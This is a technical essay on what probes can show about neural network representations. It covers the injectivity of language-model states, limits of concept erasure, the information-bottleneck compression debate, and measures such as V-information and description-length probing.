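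Rare, accidental collisions therefore hardly affect a probe study. Von Strauss found 1,713 colliding pairs after 4-bit rounding. If that sample held 100,000 texts, as in his main search, even these collisions lose at most 0.034 bits about any property within the sample. A systematic merger can lose much more because it can affect a large share of all texts. When "love him" was added to the four sentences, a left-to-right model lost 0.4 of the tag's 0.97 bits.

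According to *Information Measures for Deterministic Input-Output Systems* (2013), the information lost in a chain of deterministic systems is the sum of the information lost at each step.

### Four explanations for a low score

A probe's cross-entropy is H(T|R) plus its KL error, and H(T|R) is H(T|S) plus the loss. The KL error has two parts as well. Let A be the error that the best possible probe of the chosen type would still make, and E the further error of the probe that the researcher actually trained. Then

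H_q(T|R) = H(T|S) + I(T;S|R) + A + E

Each term corresponds to a different explanation for a low score, and any of them can bring a probe down to chance:

| Term | Explanation | Example of a probe at chance |
|---|---|---|
| H(T\|S) | The text does not settle the property | Whether the author's birthday falls on an even date |
| I(T;S\|R) | The vector lacks the information | Whether the text began with a capital letter, in an uncased model |
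| A | This type of probe is too weak | Whether two coordinates of the vector have the same sign, for a linear probe |
| E | The training data are too few | Random labels of words that never occurred in training, with one-hot vectors |

Some of these explanations are testable. If the score keeps improving as the training set grows, E is still substantial. If a larger probe does better, A contributed to the smaller probe's score. To estimate an upper limit on H(T|S), one can train a model on the text itself, since the model's cross-entropy is at least H(T|S) in expectation. If this model reaches 0.1 bits and the probe reaches 0.5, at least 0.4 bits of the probe's score must come from the other three terms.

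Later layers provide another check, because all the vectors at layer 12 together are a function of all the vectors at layer 6. A good score at layer 12 therefore proves that layer 6 as a whole contained the information, even if a probe did badly there. The one vector that the researcher probed at layer 6 may still have lacked it.

None of these checks isolates I(T;S|R). Any error that remains with more data and larger probes could come from lost information or from a probe that is still too small.

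### Why a failed probe cannot show absence

A probe bounds mutual information only from below. If its cross-entropy equals H(T), the bound is I(T;R) ≥ 0, which holds for every representation.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, defines a network's activations as bearing information about a property if and only if "we can find a successful probe". By the probe bound, a successful probe implies that the activations bear the information. Whether the converse holds depends on what counts as finding a probe. If any function of the activations counts, a lookup table qualifies, and an injective network bears information about everything its input determines. If only probes that someone has trained count, training a larger probe later could change the answer.

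Better statistical methods would not remove the difficulty. If a separate coin toss permanently assigns one of two labels to each possible vector, the vector determines the label and the mutual information is 1 bit. If a new coin toss instead decides the label each time a vector occurs, the mutual information is zero. When no vector occurs twice in the data, both cases produce any given dataset with the same probability, so no analysis of the data can tell them apart.

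Concluding from such data that information is absent requires an assumption about how the network would encode it. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) test whether a representation and an attribute are dependent by searching for functions that reveal a correlation. They explicitly assume that any dependence is smooth, so that nearby vectors tend to have similar labels. Without this restriction, they note, a complicated enough function would appear to find a dependence in a finite sample even between independent variables. Smoothness is a sensible assumption about information that another network could learn to use, but mutual information also includes dependence that is not smooth.

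### What can show it

The most direct evidence of lost information is a pair of texts with identical vectors and different labels. If the texts have probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their labels are certain, the loss is at least p₁ + p₂ times the binary entropy of p₁/(p₁ + p₂). This bound is tiny for two particular sentences, so a large loss requires collisions across a large share of the probability. In a dataset, one can group items with exactly equal vectors and check whether the labels within each group agree. No probe can fit conflicting labels on identical vectors, even in its training data.

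An argument from the architecture can cover whole classes of texts. A left-to-right model gives "bank" the same vector in "The bank was steep" and "The bank was closed", although the sense of "bank" depends on the later words. Suppose the financial sense accounts for 80% of the texts that begin with "The bank". The sense then has 0.72 bits of entropy, and the vector of "bank" gives no information about it. The best probe assigns 80% to the financial sense every time, so it looks exactly like a probe that has learned nothing. This is true at every layer and for any amount of training data.

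The information is absent only from this vector, so the model may still distinguish the two senses, and a probe on the last-token state may recover the right one. One can also give the model the text twice and probe "bank" in the second copy, where the whole sentence comes before it. To estimate how well a probe at the original position could do, one can show people or a text classifier only the words up to "bank" and measure how well they predict the sense. A classifier gives only a lower bound here too, but if people do no better, the missing context is a natural explanation for a low score.

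### Erasing a concept with a projection

Concept erasure edits a network's representations to remove an attribute such as gender while keeping as much other information as possible. Linear methods project the vectors so that they no longer vary along certain directions. *LEACE* (2023) computes such an edit from a formula. The method guarantees that no linear probe can predict the attribute afterwards, which requires all classes to have the same average vector.

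A projection merges two vectors only if they differ solely along the removed directions. Whether this happens can depend on tiny details, as a small example from *LEACE* shows. It has four equally likely points, two in each class:

- (1, 2) and (−1, 0) have the label +1.
- (1, 0) and (−1, −2) have the label −1.

Removing the second coordinate gives both classes an average of zero. It also merges each point with a point that has the opposite label, so the full bit of information about the label is lost. P is 1, and the loss again equals the bound.

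If the first point is at (1.1, 2) instead of (1, 2), the projection must remove a slightly different direction, (0.05, 2), to make the class averages equal. Up to scale, the remaining coordinate is x − 0.025y. The points labelled +1 are at 1.05 and −1, and those labelled −1 are at 1 and −0.95. Both classes average 0.025, so the best linear probe still gives each label a probability of 50%. But no two points coincide, so the projection keeps the full bit of information about the label. A probe that can separate the two outer points from the two inner ones recovers every label.

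The linear probe fails equally in both versions, although the projection destroys all the information in the first and none in the second. Vectors from a real network are much more like those in the second, because they would align exactly with the removed directions only by coincidence.

### Gender in 399,423 biographies

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, tried to remove gender from BERT's vectors for online biographies. Each biography has a binary gender label and one of 28 occupations. They first applied an orthogonal version of the LEACE projection, which removes a single dimension for a binary attribute. They then learned a second projection that makes the distributions of the two genders' vectors as similar as possible. To measure the result, they trained nonlinear probes for gender and classifiers for occupation.

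| Vectors | Dimensions kept | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| After both projections | 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| After both projections | 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Chance | – | 53.5% | 33.5% |

Removing one dimension was enough to make linear probes fail, but bringing nonlinear probes close to chance required removing more than 600, which also considerably reduced accuracy in predicting occupation.

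Probe accuracy slightly above chance is a poor guide to how much information is left. Ignoring sampling error, an accuracy of 99.4% on the original vectors means that they leave at most 0.05 bits of uncertainty about gender, so they hold at least 0.94 of its 0.997 bits. The projection to 150 dimensions preserves all of this information unless some vectors differ only in the 618 removed dimensions. But the probe's accuracy of 55.9% after the projection implies a lower bound of less than 0.01 bits.

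Saillenfest and Lemberger chose projections partly because erasure must be non-invertible, as projections are by design. But a projection can still be injective on the vectors that biographies actually produce, just as the map (x, y) → x + √2·y is injective on whole-number points but not on the whole plane.

Their two measures of erasure also give conflicting results. After FaRM, an earlier nonlinear method, probes predicted gender with 58.8% accuracy, compared with 54.1% in the table, which suggests that FaRM erased less. But the description length, Voita and Titov's measure, was 236.9 kilobits after FaRM and 193.5 after the 50-dimensional projection, which suggests that FaRM erased more.

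Probe results also depend on the experimental set-up. Saillenfest and Lemberger measured a probe accuracy of 56.4% after KRaM, another nonlinear erasure method, which is about 3 points above chance. Akbari and colleagues tested KRaM among other methods on the same kind of BERT vectors from this dataset, trained several types of nonlinear probe and reported the most accurate one. Even with the best of the earlier methods, accuracy was 8 points above chance. The gap may be due to stronger probes or to differences in how each group implemented the erasure methods. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) provides more direct evidence that the choice of probe matters. Its method hides gender reasonably well from probes that use the same kernel (a fixed way of comparing vectors) as the erasure, but other nonlinear probes still recover it.

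### What complete erasure would require

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) object that earlier nonlinear methods leave unclear whether an attribute is gone or "merely harder to recover". They define erasure as zero mutual information between the attribute C and the edited vector Z. In their method, an encoder computes Z from the original vector, and a decoder reconstructs the original from Z and C. They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and Z is independent of C, Z holds as much information about the original vector as any representation independent of C can.

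The theorem itself assumes that the original vector is an injective function of C and a remainder independent of C. The encoder, however, must not be injective. If the biography determines the gender, zero mutual information means that every value of Z must come from biographies of both genders, in the same proportion as in the whole population, so complete erasure consists of harmful collisions.

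Simai and colleagues state that training on finite data is not guaranteed to reach this ideal. Their evidence that it comes close is dependence tests and nonlinear probes on new data, both of which have the usual limits. A practical eraser may still protect well against the probes an attacker is likely to use. Adding random noise to Z would also make part of the information loss real, because even an ideal observer could then confuse vectors that lie close together.

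Like lower-casing, editing the text before it reaches the network guarantees exact collisions. If a program replaces "he" and "she" with "they" and every name with a placeholder, the representation can hold no more information about gender than the edited text does. The edited text can still contain a substantial amount, since some of the 28 occupations are much more common among women than among men.

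## What can a probe result show when the assumption holds?

Two injective representations of the same texts carry the same information about every property, namely I(T;S). If R₁ and R₂ are two such representations, any difference between their expected probe estimates comes from the probes' errors:

estimate(R₁) − estimate(R₂) = KL(probe on R₂) − KL(probe on R₁)

R₁ and R₂ can be two layers of one network, or the same layer before and after training. The theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues applies to both comparisons. In the networks it covers, the last-token state is almost surely injective at every layer after the embeddings, whether the weights are random or trained. Suppose a probe's estimate is 2.9 bits at layer 3 and 3.3 bits at layer 9. Ignoring sampling error, the probe at layer 3 has 0.4 bits more error, and layer 9 contains no more information than layer 3. If a probe does better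 on a trained network than on an untrained copy, training has made the property easier for that probe to predict without adding any information about it.

### Why layer curves rise and fall

Probe estimates can rise and then fall with depth even when the true information is constant. Take the four sentences about love again, and suppose that three layers of a network place their vectors for "love" as follows:

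| Layer | Nouns | Verbs | True information | Best linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Middle | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) | 1 bit | Close to 1 bit |
| Late | (2, 0) and (−2, 0) | (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | 1 bit | 0 bits |

No two sentences share a vector at any layer. In the early and late layers, the vectors for nouns and verbs have the same average, so the best a linear probe can do is assign each tag a probability of 50%. In the middle layer, the first coordinate of each vector is the tag.

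Choi and colleagues explain the curve of their speech model in this way, except that they allow the true information to fall with depth. Under injectivity it can't fall, so every change in the curve comes from an opposite change in the probe's error. They tested their explanation by varying the probe and the task. The model was XLS-R, a transformer with 300 million parameters trained on speech in many languages. The recordings came from a six-language collection that marks where each word and phoneme (speech sound) begins and ends. After removing rare classes, they had 76 words and 99 phonemes for the probes to predict.

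They compared a linear probe, a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units, and fine-tuning, which retrains all later layers of the model together with a linear classifier. Fine-tuning counts as a probe because the probe bound holds for any function of a layer's output. For words, fine-tuning gave the highest estimates and the linear probe the lowest. The late layers therefore held word information that the linear probe did not recover.

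The fine-tuning estimates are also biased, because a fine-tuned probe at layer 6 can reproduce any fine-tuned probe at layer 12 by leaving layers 7 to 12 unchanged. With perfect training, the estimates can therefore only stay level or fall with depth, even if the information is constant. The estimates dropped steeply near the end of the network, where little remains to retrain.

The shape of the linear probe's curve also depended on the task. It had no peak for phonemes, and the peak for words faded as Choi and colleagues removed more of the rarer words. The fine-tuning estimate, as a share of the labels' entropy, hardly changed. So a peak in the middle layers doesn't show where a model processes words in general, since a different word list can remove it. The choice of score also matters, because in the earlier layers fine-tuning gave higher estimates in bits than the linear probe but slightly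 lower accuracy.

Choi and colleagues propose judging a layer by the gap between classes. Suppose two classes are equally common, and a linear score w·x + b is above 0 for one and below −d for the other. They state that a linear probe then underestimates the true information by less than e⁻ᵈ nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The printed proof uses Jensen's inequality in the wrong direction, but the bound holds for cross-entropy because a suitable probe's loss is less than ln(1 + e⁻ᵈ) nats on every example. However, doubling w and b also doubles d. If any gap separates the classes, large enough weights make the error arbitrarily small, so the gap can rank layers only if something limits the weights, such as a penalty or a short training run.

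### One neuron is enough

The equality of information holds for far smaller representations than a whole layer. Let rₖ(s; θ) be coordinate k of the last-token state, which is a single number. For two different texts, the difference

rₖ(s; θ) − rₖ(s′; θ)

is an analytic function of the parameters, as the squared distance between the full states is. The proof for full states therefore works here too, provided that some parameter setting makes the texts differ in coordinate k.

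The construction by Nikolaou and colleagues makes the states of the two texts differ in at least one coordinate, say j. We can exchange coordinates j and k throughout the network, in every embedding, position vector and layer-normalisation parameter, and in the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices. No operation in the network depends on the order of the coordinates, so the new network computes the same states with entries j and k exchanged. Its states for the two texts therefore differ in coordinate k.

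The rest of the proof carries over unchanged, so with probability one

I(T;rₖ) = I(T;S)

for every coordinate k, every property T and every layer after the embeddings, whether or not anyone has trained the network. If the state has 4,096 coordinates, each of them alone carries as much information as all 4,096 together.

Similar observations exist for simpler networks. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) point out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that a deterministic network can store its input in arbitrarily fine variations of its activations, even if deeper layers have fewer neurons. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) notes that different inputs produce different activations with probability one if the network has infinite precision, random initial weights and invertible activation functions.

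Finite precision affects a single coordinate at much smaller sample sizes than a whole state. A 16-bit number has at most 65,536 values, so among 100,000 texts, more than 34,000 must share their value with another text. The searches for collisions between whole states found none in samples of that size. But sharing a value doesn't necessarily remove much information about a particular property. The part-of-speech tags in the English data had an entropy of 3.61 bits, far less than the 16 bits a coordinate can hold. The loss depends on how often texts with different tags share a value.

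The single-coordinate result makes mutual information a poor measure of what a representation contains, though it gives no reason to doubt the injectivity theorem. Researchers usually want such a measure to distinguish a layer from one of its neurons, or a network that has learned grammar from one with random weights, but in exact arithmetic I(T;R) is the same for all of them. In finite precision it can differ, but the differences depend on the number format as well as on what the network has learned.

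### The dispute over compression

A similar problem had already arisen in research on how networks learn. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tracked how much information each layer of a small classifier had about its input X and about the correct label. They reported that information about both increased at first, and that information about the input then decreased, which they called compression. According to their information bottleneck theory of deep learning, compression explains why networks do well on new examples.

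The input had 4,096 equally likely patterns, so its entropy was 12 bits. If a layer gives every pattern its own vector, it has 12 bits of information about the input throughout training, so compression is impossible. But Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby sorted each neuron's activation into one of 30 equal intervals, or bins, between −1 and 1, and calculated the information in the bins rather than in the exact activations.

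A single neuron is enough to produce both phases. Suppose it multiplies its input by a weight and applies tanh, an activation function that levels off at −1 and 1. The inputs 1 and 2 are equally likely, and the weight grows during training:

| Weight | Outputs for inputs 1 and 2 | Information in the bins | True information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 and 0.020 (same bin) | 0 bits | 1 bit |
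| 0.1 | 0.100 and 0.197 (different bins) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 3 | 0.99505 and 0.99999 (same bin) | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, analysed a neuron like this with a Gaussian input. As the weight grows, the information in the bins rises and then falls towards 1 bit, because nearly all outputs end up in the two outermost bins. With ReLU, which has no upper limit, the information keeps rising. Full networks also showed compression with tanh but not with ReLU.

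Saxe and colleagues also found no clear link between compression and performance on new data. Linear networks generalised well without compressing. When they trained the tanh network on only 30% of the data, it overfitted while compression continued. Compression also appeared when every step used the whole training set, which contradicts the theory's proposal that compression depends on the randomness of training.

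Saxe and colleagues' most important objection for probing is that binning is not part of the network. They describe linear networks that compute identical outputs from the same inputs, but whose hidden layers have different amounts of information about the input once the researcher adds noise to measure it. The estimate therefore depends on the network's internal scale and the chosen noise or bins, as well as on what the network computes.

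Goldfeld and colleagues investigated what the binned estimates had been measuring. They added noise, a small random number, to every hidden neuron's output during and after training. The noise makes nearby activations hard for even an ideal observer to distinguish, so the true information is no longer constant. Small amounts of noise hardly changed performance. A network for recognising handwritten digits made about 50 errors on the validation images with no noise or with noise of standard deviation 0.05, and about 51 at 0.1.

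In a noisy tanh network with the same design as the one from 2017, information about the input rose while the activations spread out and fell once inputs of the same class began to cluster. When Goldfeld and colleagues constrained the weights to prevent tight clusters, this compression almost disappeared, yet test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the constraint. A noisy network with linear activations also showed compression, so clustering doesn't require an activation function that levels off.

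The binned estimates rose and fell in the same pattern. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the experiments on deterministic networks had measured clustering at a resolution set by the bin size. With small enough bins, the estimates for the 2017 network approached 12 bits and stayed there.

Binning can also be too fine to show clustering, even with two bins per neuron. In the digit network without added noise, Goldfeld and colleagues kept only the sign of each activation. The entropy of these sign patterns was still about ln(10,000) nats at every layer throughout training, so nearly all of the 10,000 images had a unique pattern. Yet the entropy of individual neurons in the third layer fell, and images of the same digit moved closer together relative to images of other digits. A layer can therefore stay almost injective at a very coarse resolution while training changes its geometry considerably.

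Later work has not settled how common compression is. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) objects that Saxe and colleagues used one range of bins for all ReLU layers and stages of training, which can put all of a layer's activations into the lowest bin. It reports compression when the bins adapt to each layer's activity. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) found no clear large-scale compression in a noisy network, and the number of fitting and compression phases seemed to vary between layers.

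Researchers agree more about deterministic networks. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) calls estimating a deterministic layer's information about its input "problematic, if not futile", and *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) calls the quantity itself "vacuous". *Information Bottleneck* recommends networks that compute with very few bits, which are an alternative to adding noise. Their activations have so few possible values that researchers can calculate the information exactly, and a layer does not trivially retain all the information in its input.

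The binned estimate and the probe estimate are both lower bounds on the true information, which injectivity keeps constant. The bins are a function of the activations, so by the data-processing inequality they can't hold more information than the activations do. When either estimate changes, the only change is in how far it falls below the true information. Researchers made progress in the compression dispute by working out what determines this gap. For a linear probe, the corresponding question is how the network arranges the vectors of different classes.

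### Does a perfect probe only teach us about language?

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe provides insights about language and not about the representation. This is correct if injectivity holds, because neither the probe's estimate nor its gain over an estimate from the word alone would depend on the network.

Real probes make errors, however, and those errors depend on the representation. In Turkish, for example, the best probe did better with fastText vectors than with BERT's. If BERT's vectors determine their words, they hold at least as much information about the tag as fastText's do, so the result shows that this type of probe learned the tags better from fastText. The comparison measures how easily a probe can learn from the two representations, not how much information they hold.

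Pimentel and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend that future work focus on ease of extraction and acknowledge that a simple probe may reveal how a representation structures its information. Their argument therefore rules out mutual information as the aim of probing a representation, but not probing itself.

The injectivity assumption also leaves little reason to use a frozen network for studying language. A researcher who wants to know how much a sentence adds to a word's identity needs the smallest possible prediction error and is free to retrain the network to get it. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, retraining the later layers gave higher estimates than a linear probe on the same layer.

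### Is a failed probe ever due to missing information?

Nikolaou and colleagues are much more optimistic. They argue that if a probe fails, it is "not because the information is missing", and that injectivity gives probing a "sound foundation". The first claim is correct for the last-token state, within the limits of their theorem. Injectivity rules out lost information as an explanation for a low score, leaving the text, the type of probe and the amount of training data as possible explanations. The claim doesn't extend to every vector in the network, since a left-to-right model's vector for "bank" lacks any information that comes only from later words.

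If injectivity holds, a model's state determines every property of the text, so finding one of them with a probe is not a discovery. Suppose a very large probe predicts the subject of a sentence from a trained model's last-token state. The state of an untrained copy also determines the subject, so the probe's success doesn't show that the model learned to encode subjects. A linear probe's success is more informative because injectivity doesn't guarantee it. If, given the same amount of data, a linear probe succeeds on the trained model and fails on the untrained copy, training has made subjects easier to extract.

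The mere presence of information matters more for privacy, because an attacker can choose any decoder, whether or not the model itself could read the information. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that anyone who stores or transmits a model's hidden states is in effect handling the user's text and should have the same data-protection duties. The practical risk still depends on computation, since their algorithm needs the state at every position.

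### Information that is present and information that the network uses

A network's later layers are a fixed decoder and may not use most of the information an ideal observer could recover. In the test with the quick brown fox, for example, the final state identifies the Wikipedia passage that came first, but predicting "dog" doesn't require that information. In an injective network, information about the whole text survives to the last layer, so finding a property there is no evidence that the network has used it.

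*Representation in large language models* uses a map of Toronto to illustrate the difference between carrying information about something and representing it. The map carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. A person navigating with the map relies only on the information about the streets, so the map represents the streets and not the ink. On this account, an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, this use enables reliable behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Under injectivity, a last-token state meets the first condition for every feature that the text provides any information about. The first condition therefore rules out almost nothing, and whether the state represents such a feature depends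 on the other three.

Harding also requires that the system use the information and that a representation be capable of error. In one of Harding's examples, BERT has learned to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that the model mistook the noun "waltzes" for a verb. But if the activations determine the sentence, an ideal observer would recover the correct tag from them. The activations can therefore encode the wrong tag only relative to a less capable decoder, and the relevant decoder for explaining the error is the rest of BERT.

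Nobody can directly observe how BERT's later layers decode a tag, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. A suitable probe should be no more powerful than the layers it replaces. If those layers are linear, for example, the probe should be linear too. To test whether the network uses a property, a researcher would change an activation so that all suitable probes become less certain about the property, leave the activation otherwise unchanged, and check whether the network does worse at its task. Harding doesn't specify exactly which probes are suitable, but under injectivity some restriction is necessary, because otherwise a lookup table would qualify.

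The restriction can also be too tight. In the three-layer example, a linear probe extracts no information about the tag from the early layer, yet the middle layer computes the tag from those same vectors. So when a linear probe fails at one layer, the next layer may still be able to use the information.

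## Which measures can tell injective representations apart?

Suppose someone encrypts every document in a collection with the basic form of RSA, an encryption scheme in which the same text always produces the same ciphertext. Different documents get different ciphertexts, so a ciphertext holds exactly as much information about its document's topic as the plain text does. An observer with unlimited computing power could identify the document behind any ciphertext by encrypting every possible document with the public key and finding the match. Anyone with limited computing power and no secret key would do little better than guess the topic.

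Hewitt and colleagues give an example closer to probing, a representation that assigns each sentence a unique whole number. If BERT is injective, this representation has the same mutual information with any property as BERT's vectors, yet BERT's vectors are far more useful. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that probing shouldn't aim to estimate mutual information at all.

A measure that distinguishes the ciphertext from the plain text has to limit the observer. In the earlier four-part formula for a probe's cross-entropy, two injective representations can differ only in A, the error of the best probe of the chosen type, and E, the additional error of the trained probe. Some measures limit the probe and compare representations by A, while others limit the training data and also count E.

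### Limiting the probe

Cryptographers judge a cipher by what an adversary with limited computation can learn from it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, apply the same idea to prediction. The researcher chooses a family V of probes. The V-entropy is the lowest expected cross-entropy that probes in the family can reach or approach:

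H_V(T|R) = inf E[−log₂ q(t|r)], over all q in V

H_V(T) is the same quantity for probes that receive no input. The difference is the V-information, or usable information:

I_V(R→T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|R)

For every prediction that a probe in the family can make, the family of probes must also contain one that makes that prediction whatever the input. This condition guarantees that V-information is never negative. Linear probes meet the condition because they can set all their weights to zero and keep only the bias.

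If V contains every function, V-information equals mutual information. For a smaller family that can still predict any fixed distribution of labels,

I_V(R→T) = I(T;R) − A

Any difference in V-information between two injective representations is therefore a difference in A. In the three-layer example from the previous section, the linear V-information about the tag of "love" goes from 0 bits to 1 and back to 0. The step from the early to the middle layer increases usable information, whereas the data-processing inequality implies that no such step can increase mutual information.

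A restricted form of the inequality still holds. If applying a function f and then any probe in V is always equivalent to applying another probe in V, then f can't increase V-information, because a probe in V can make the same predictions directly from R. A linear map followed by a linear probe is itself a linear probe, so only non-linear steps can increase the information usable by linear probes.

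Xu and colleagues show that, for linear probes that predict a Gaussian of fixed width, V-information equals R² multiplied by the variance of the target. The R² scores of the image-patch decoders described earlier therefore measured information usable by a linear observer.

V-information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. In the earlier coin-toss example, no dataset without repeated vectors can show whether the mutual information is 1 bit or zero. For a small family of probes and many possible vectors, the V-information is close to zero either way, since simple probes can't fit that many random labels. Xu and colleagues prove that with N examples, the estimation error is at most

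4 × (complexity of V) + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The complexity term measures how well the family can fit random noise, and B limits the size of the log-probabilities. If B is 5 nats, 200,000 examples make the second term about 0.09 bits at 95% confidence. That is a loose guarantee for probing, where many of the differences between representations are of about that size. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best probe in the family, which it rarely does exactly, so published values of V-information include some of E.

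*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the same definition to compare representations, and notes that a highly non-linear encoding can contain much information in total but little that is usable. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls V-information "observer-relative" and uses a version for single examples, whose value can be negative. If a probe without input gives the correct tag a probability of 0.5 and a probe with the vector gives it 0.1, the vector contributes log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.3 bits on that example. The average over all examples still can't be negative for the best probes in the family.

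### Usable information beyond a baseline

Conditional probing, which gives the probe a baseline vector B together with the representation, estimates a conditional form of V-information:

I_V(R→T|B) = H_V(T|B) − H_V(T|B,R)

In practice, Hewitt and colleagues train one probe on B concatenated with R and another on B concatenated with a vector of zeros, then subtract one score from the other. They compared this with the more common method of probing R and B separately and subtracting the scores. The results below, in bits, are for linear probes on ELMo's two contextual layers, with the context-free layer as the baseline.

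| Property | Layer 1, separate probes | Layer 2, separate probes | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

With separate probes, the second layer trailed the first by 0.04 bits for part of speech. Conditional probing halved the gap, so about half of it was information that a linear probe could already get from the word alone. The effect was clearer in RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve layers. Part-of-speech information appeared to fade in the later layers when measured with separate probes, but conditional probing showed that the part the input layer can't supply stays accessible much deeper into the network.

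In theory, the conditional value can't be lower than the difference between separate probes, because a linear probe on the pair can always give the baseline zero weight. Yet for sentiment at layer 1, the conditional value is 0.17 bits and the difference is 0.18. Imperfect training, a finite test set or rounding could explain this, and differences of 0.01 bits in the table are too small to interpret.

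The method can also miss information that depends on both inputs together. Suppose B and R each supply an independent random bit, and the property is whether the two bits match. Once B is known, R gives an ideal observer 1 bit of information about the property. A linear probe on the pair gains nothing from R, because it can add the two bits but can't test whether they match.

### A probe built like part of the network

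Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* that a probe used to understand a network should have exactly the same architecture as the component whose input it examines. The probe's V-information is then the most information that component could extract. A model's last layer is usually a linear map followed by a softmax, so its probe should be linear. The principle also makes concrete Harding's requirement that a probe be no more powerful than the layers it stands in for.

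Their example is the attention head, the only kind of component in a transformer that has access to several words at once. The attentional probe has the same form and size as one of the model's heads, but it learns its own matrices K and Q. For the vectors of words i and j, it computes the score

α_ij = (K r_i)ᵀ (Q r_j)

and a softmax over j turns these scores into attention weights. The probability of a syntax tree is the product of the weights on its links, divided by the sum of such products over all possible trees. A sentence has far too many trees to list, but a theorem from graph theory gives the sum directly.

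The probe extracted up to 28.0 bits about the syntax tree of an English sentence from BERT's vectors, 27.7 from ALBERT's and 25.5 from RoBERTa's. These are 90%, 89% and 82% of 31.2 bits, the best estimate of the mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues used this estimate for all three models because they take the mutual information to be the same for every contextual representation. The percentages therefore depend on the injectivity assumption, but the numbers of bits extracted don't.

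An untrained transformer with BERT's architecture gave much lower values, so training made more of the syntactic information available to an attention head.

The probe gives only an upper limit on how much syntactic information a single head extracts, and the paper doesn't establish how far below that limit BERT's actual use falls. When the researchers put the attention weights of BERT's own heads into the tree formula, no head's weights strongly resembled syntax trees. Each head might use only part of the tree, or BERT might not need most of this information. A group of heads followed by a feed-forward layer could also extract more than any single head.

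### How many bits does it take to send the labels?

A probe trained on a million examples may do equally well on two representations even if it needed far more of them to learn from one than from the other. Description-length probing, which Voita and Titov introduced, uses a score that also reflects how hard the labels are to learn from a representation. If Alice and Bob both have the representations but only Alice has the labels, the description length is the number of bits she needs to send him all the labels.

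In the online code, Alice sends Bob the labels in blocks. Neither has a trained probe for the first block, so each label in it takes log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible labels. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block, using −log₂ q(t|r) bits for each label. After each block, they retrain on all the labels sent so far, until Bob has the full set.

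Take eight examples with two possible labels. Suppose a probe learns quickly from representation R₁ and slowly from R₂:

| Labels sent | Training examples | Probability of the correct label, R₁ | Bits | Probability of the correct label, R₂ | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 3–4 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 5–8 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.7 | 2.06 |
| Total | | | 2.94 | | 6.06 |

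After training on all eight examples, the probe might give each correct label a probability of 0.95 with either representation. A standard score would then be the same for both, but the code is twice as long for R₂. Sending the labels with the final probe would take 0.59 bits. Voita and Titov treat the rest, 2.35 bits for R₁ and 5.47 for R₂, as the number of bits needed to describe the probe itself.

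They also use a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly. Its length is the expected number of bits needed to encode the labels plus the KL divergence between a distribution over the weights and a prior that she and Bob agreed on beforehand. Weights that don't need to be precise take fewer bits to send.

An experiment with ELMo compared 45 part-of-speech tags with a control task's random word labels. Code lengths are for the online code, in thousands of bits.

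| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random labels | Code length, real tags | Code length, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First contextual | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second contextual | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the context-free layer, the probe predicted the random labels more accurately than the real tags, but the random labels needed a much longer code. A context-free vector completely determines a word's random label but leaves open the tag of a word like "love", so even an ideal observer would predict the random labels more accurately. The random labels need a longer code because they are harder to learn, since the probe has to memorise a separate label for each word. Voita and Titov say that accuracy is wrong here and description length is right, but the two measure different things.

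Description length also separates trained from random weights. In a second experiment, on a larger dataset, tag accuracy on the first contextual layer was 97.8% for the trained ELMo and 95.7% for a version with random weights above the embeddings. The online code was 53% longer for the random version. If both versions are injective, all of the difference in code length reflects how hard the tags are to learn. However, the theorem for transformers doesn't establish injectivity for a recurrent network like ELMo.

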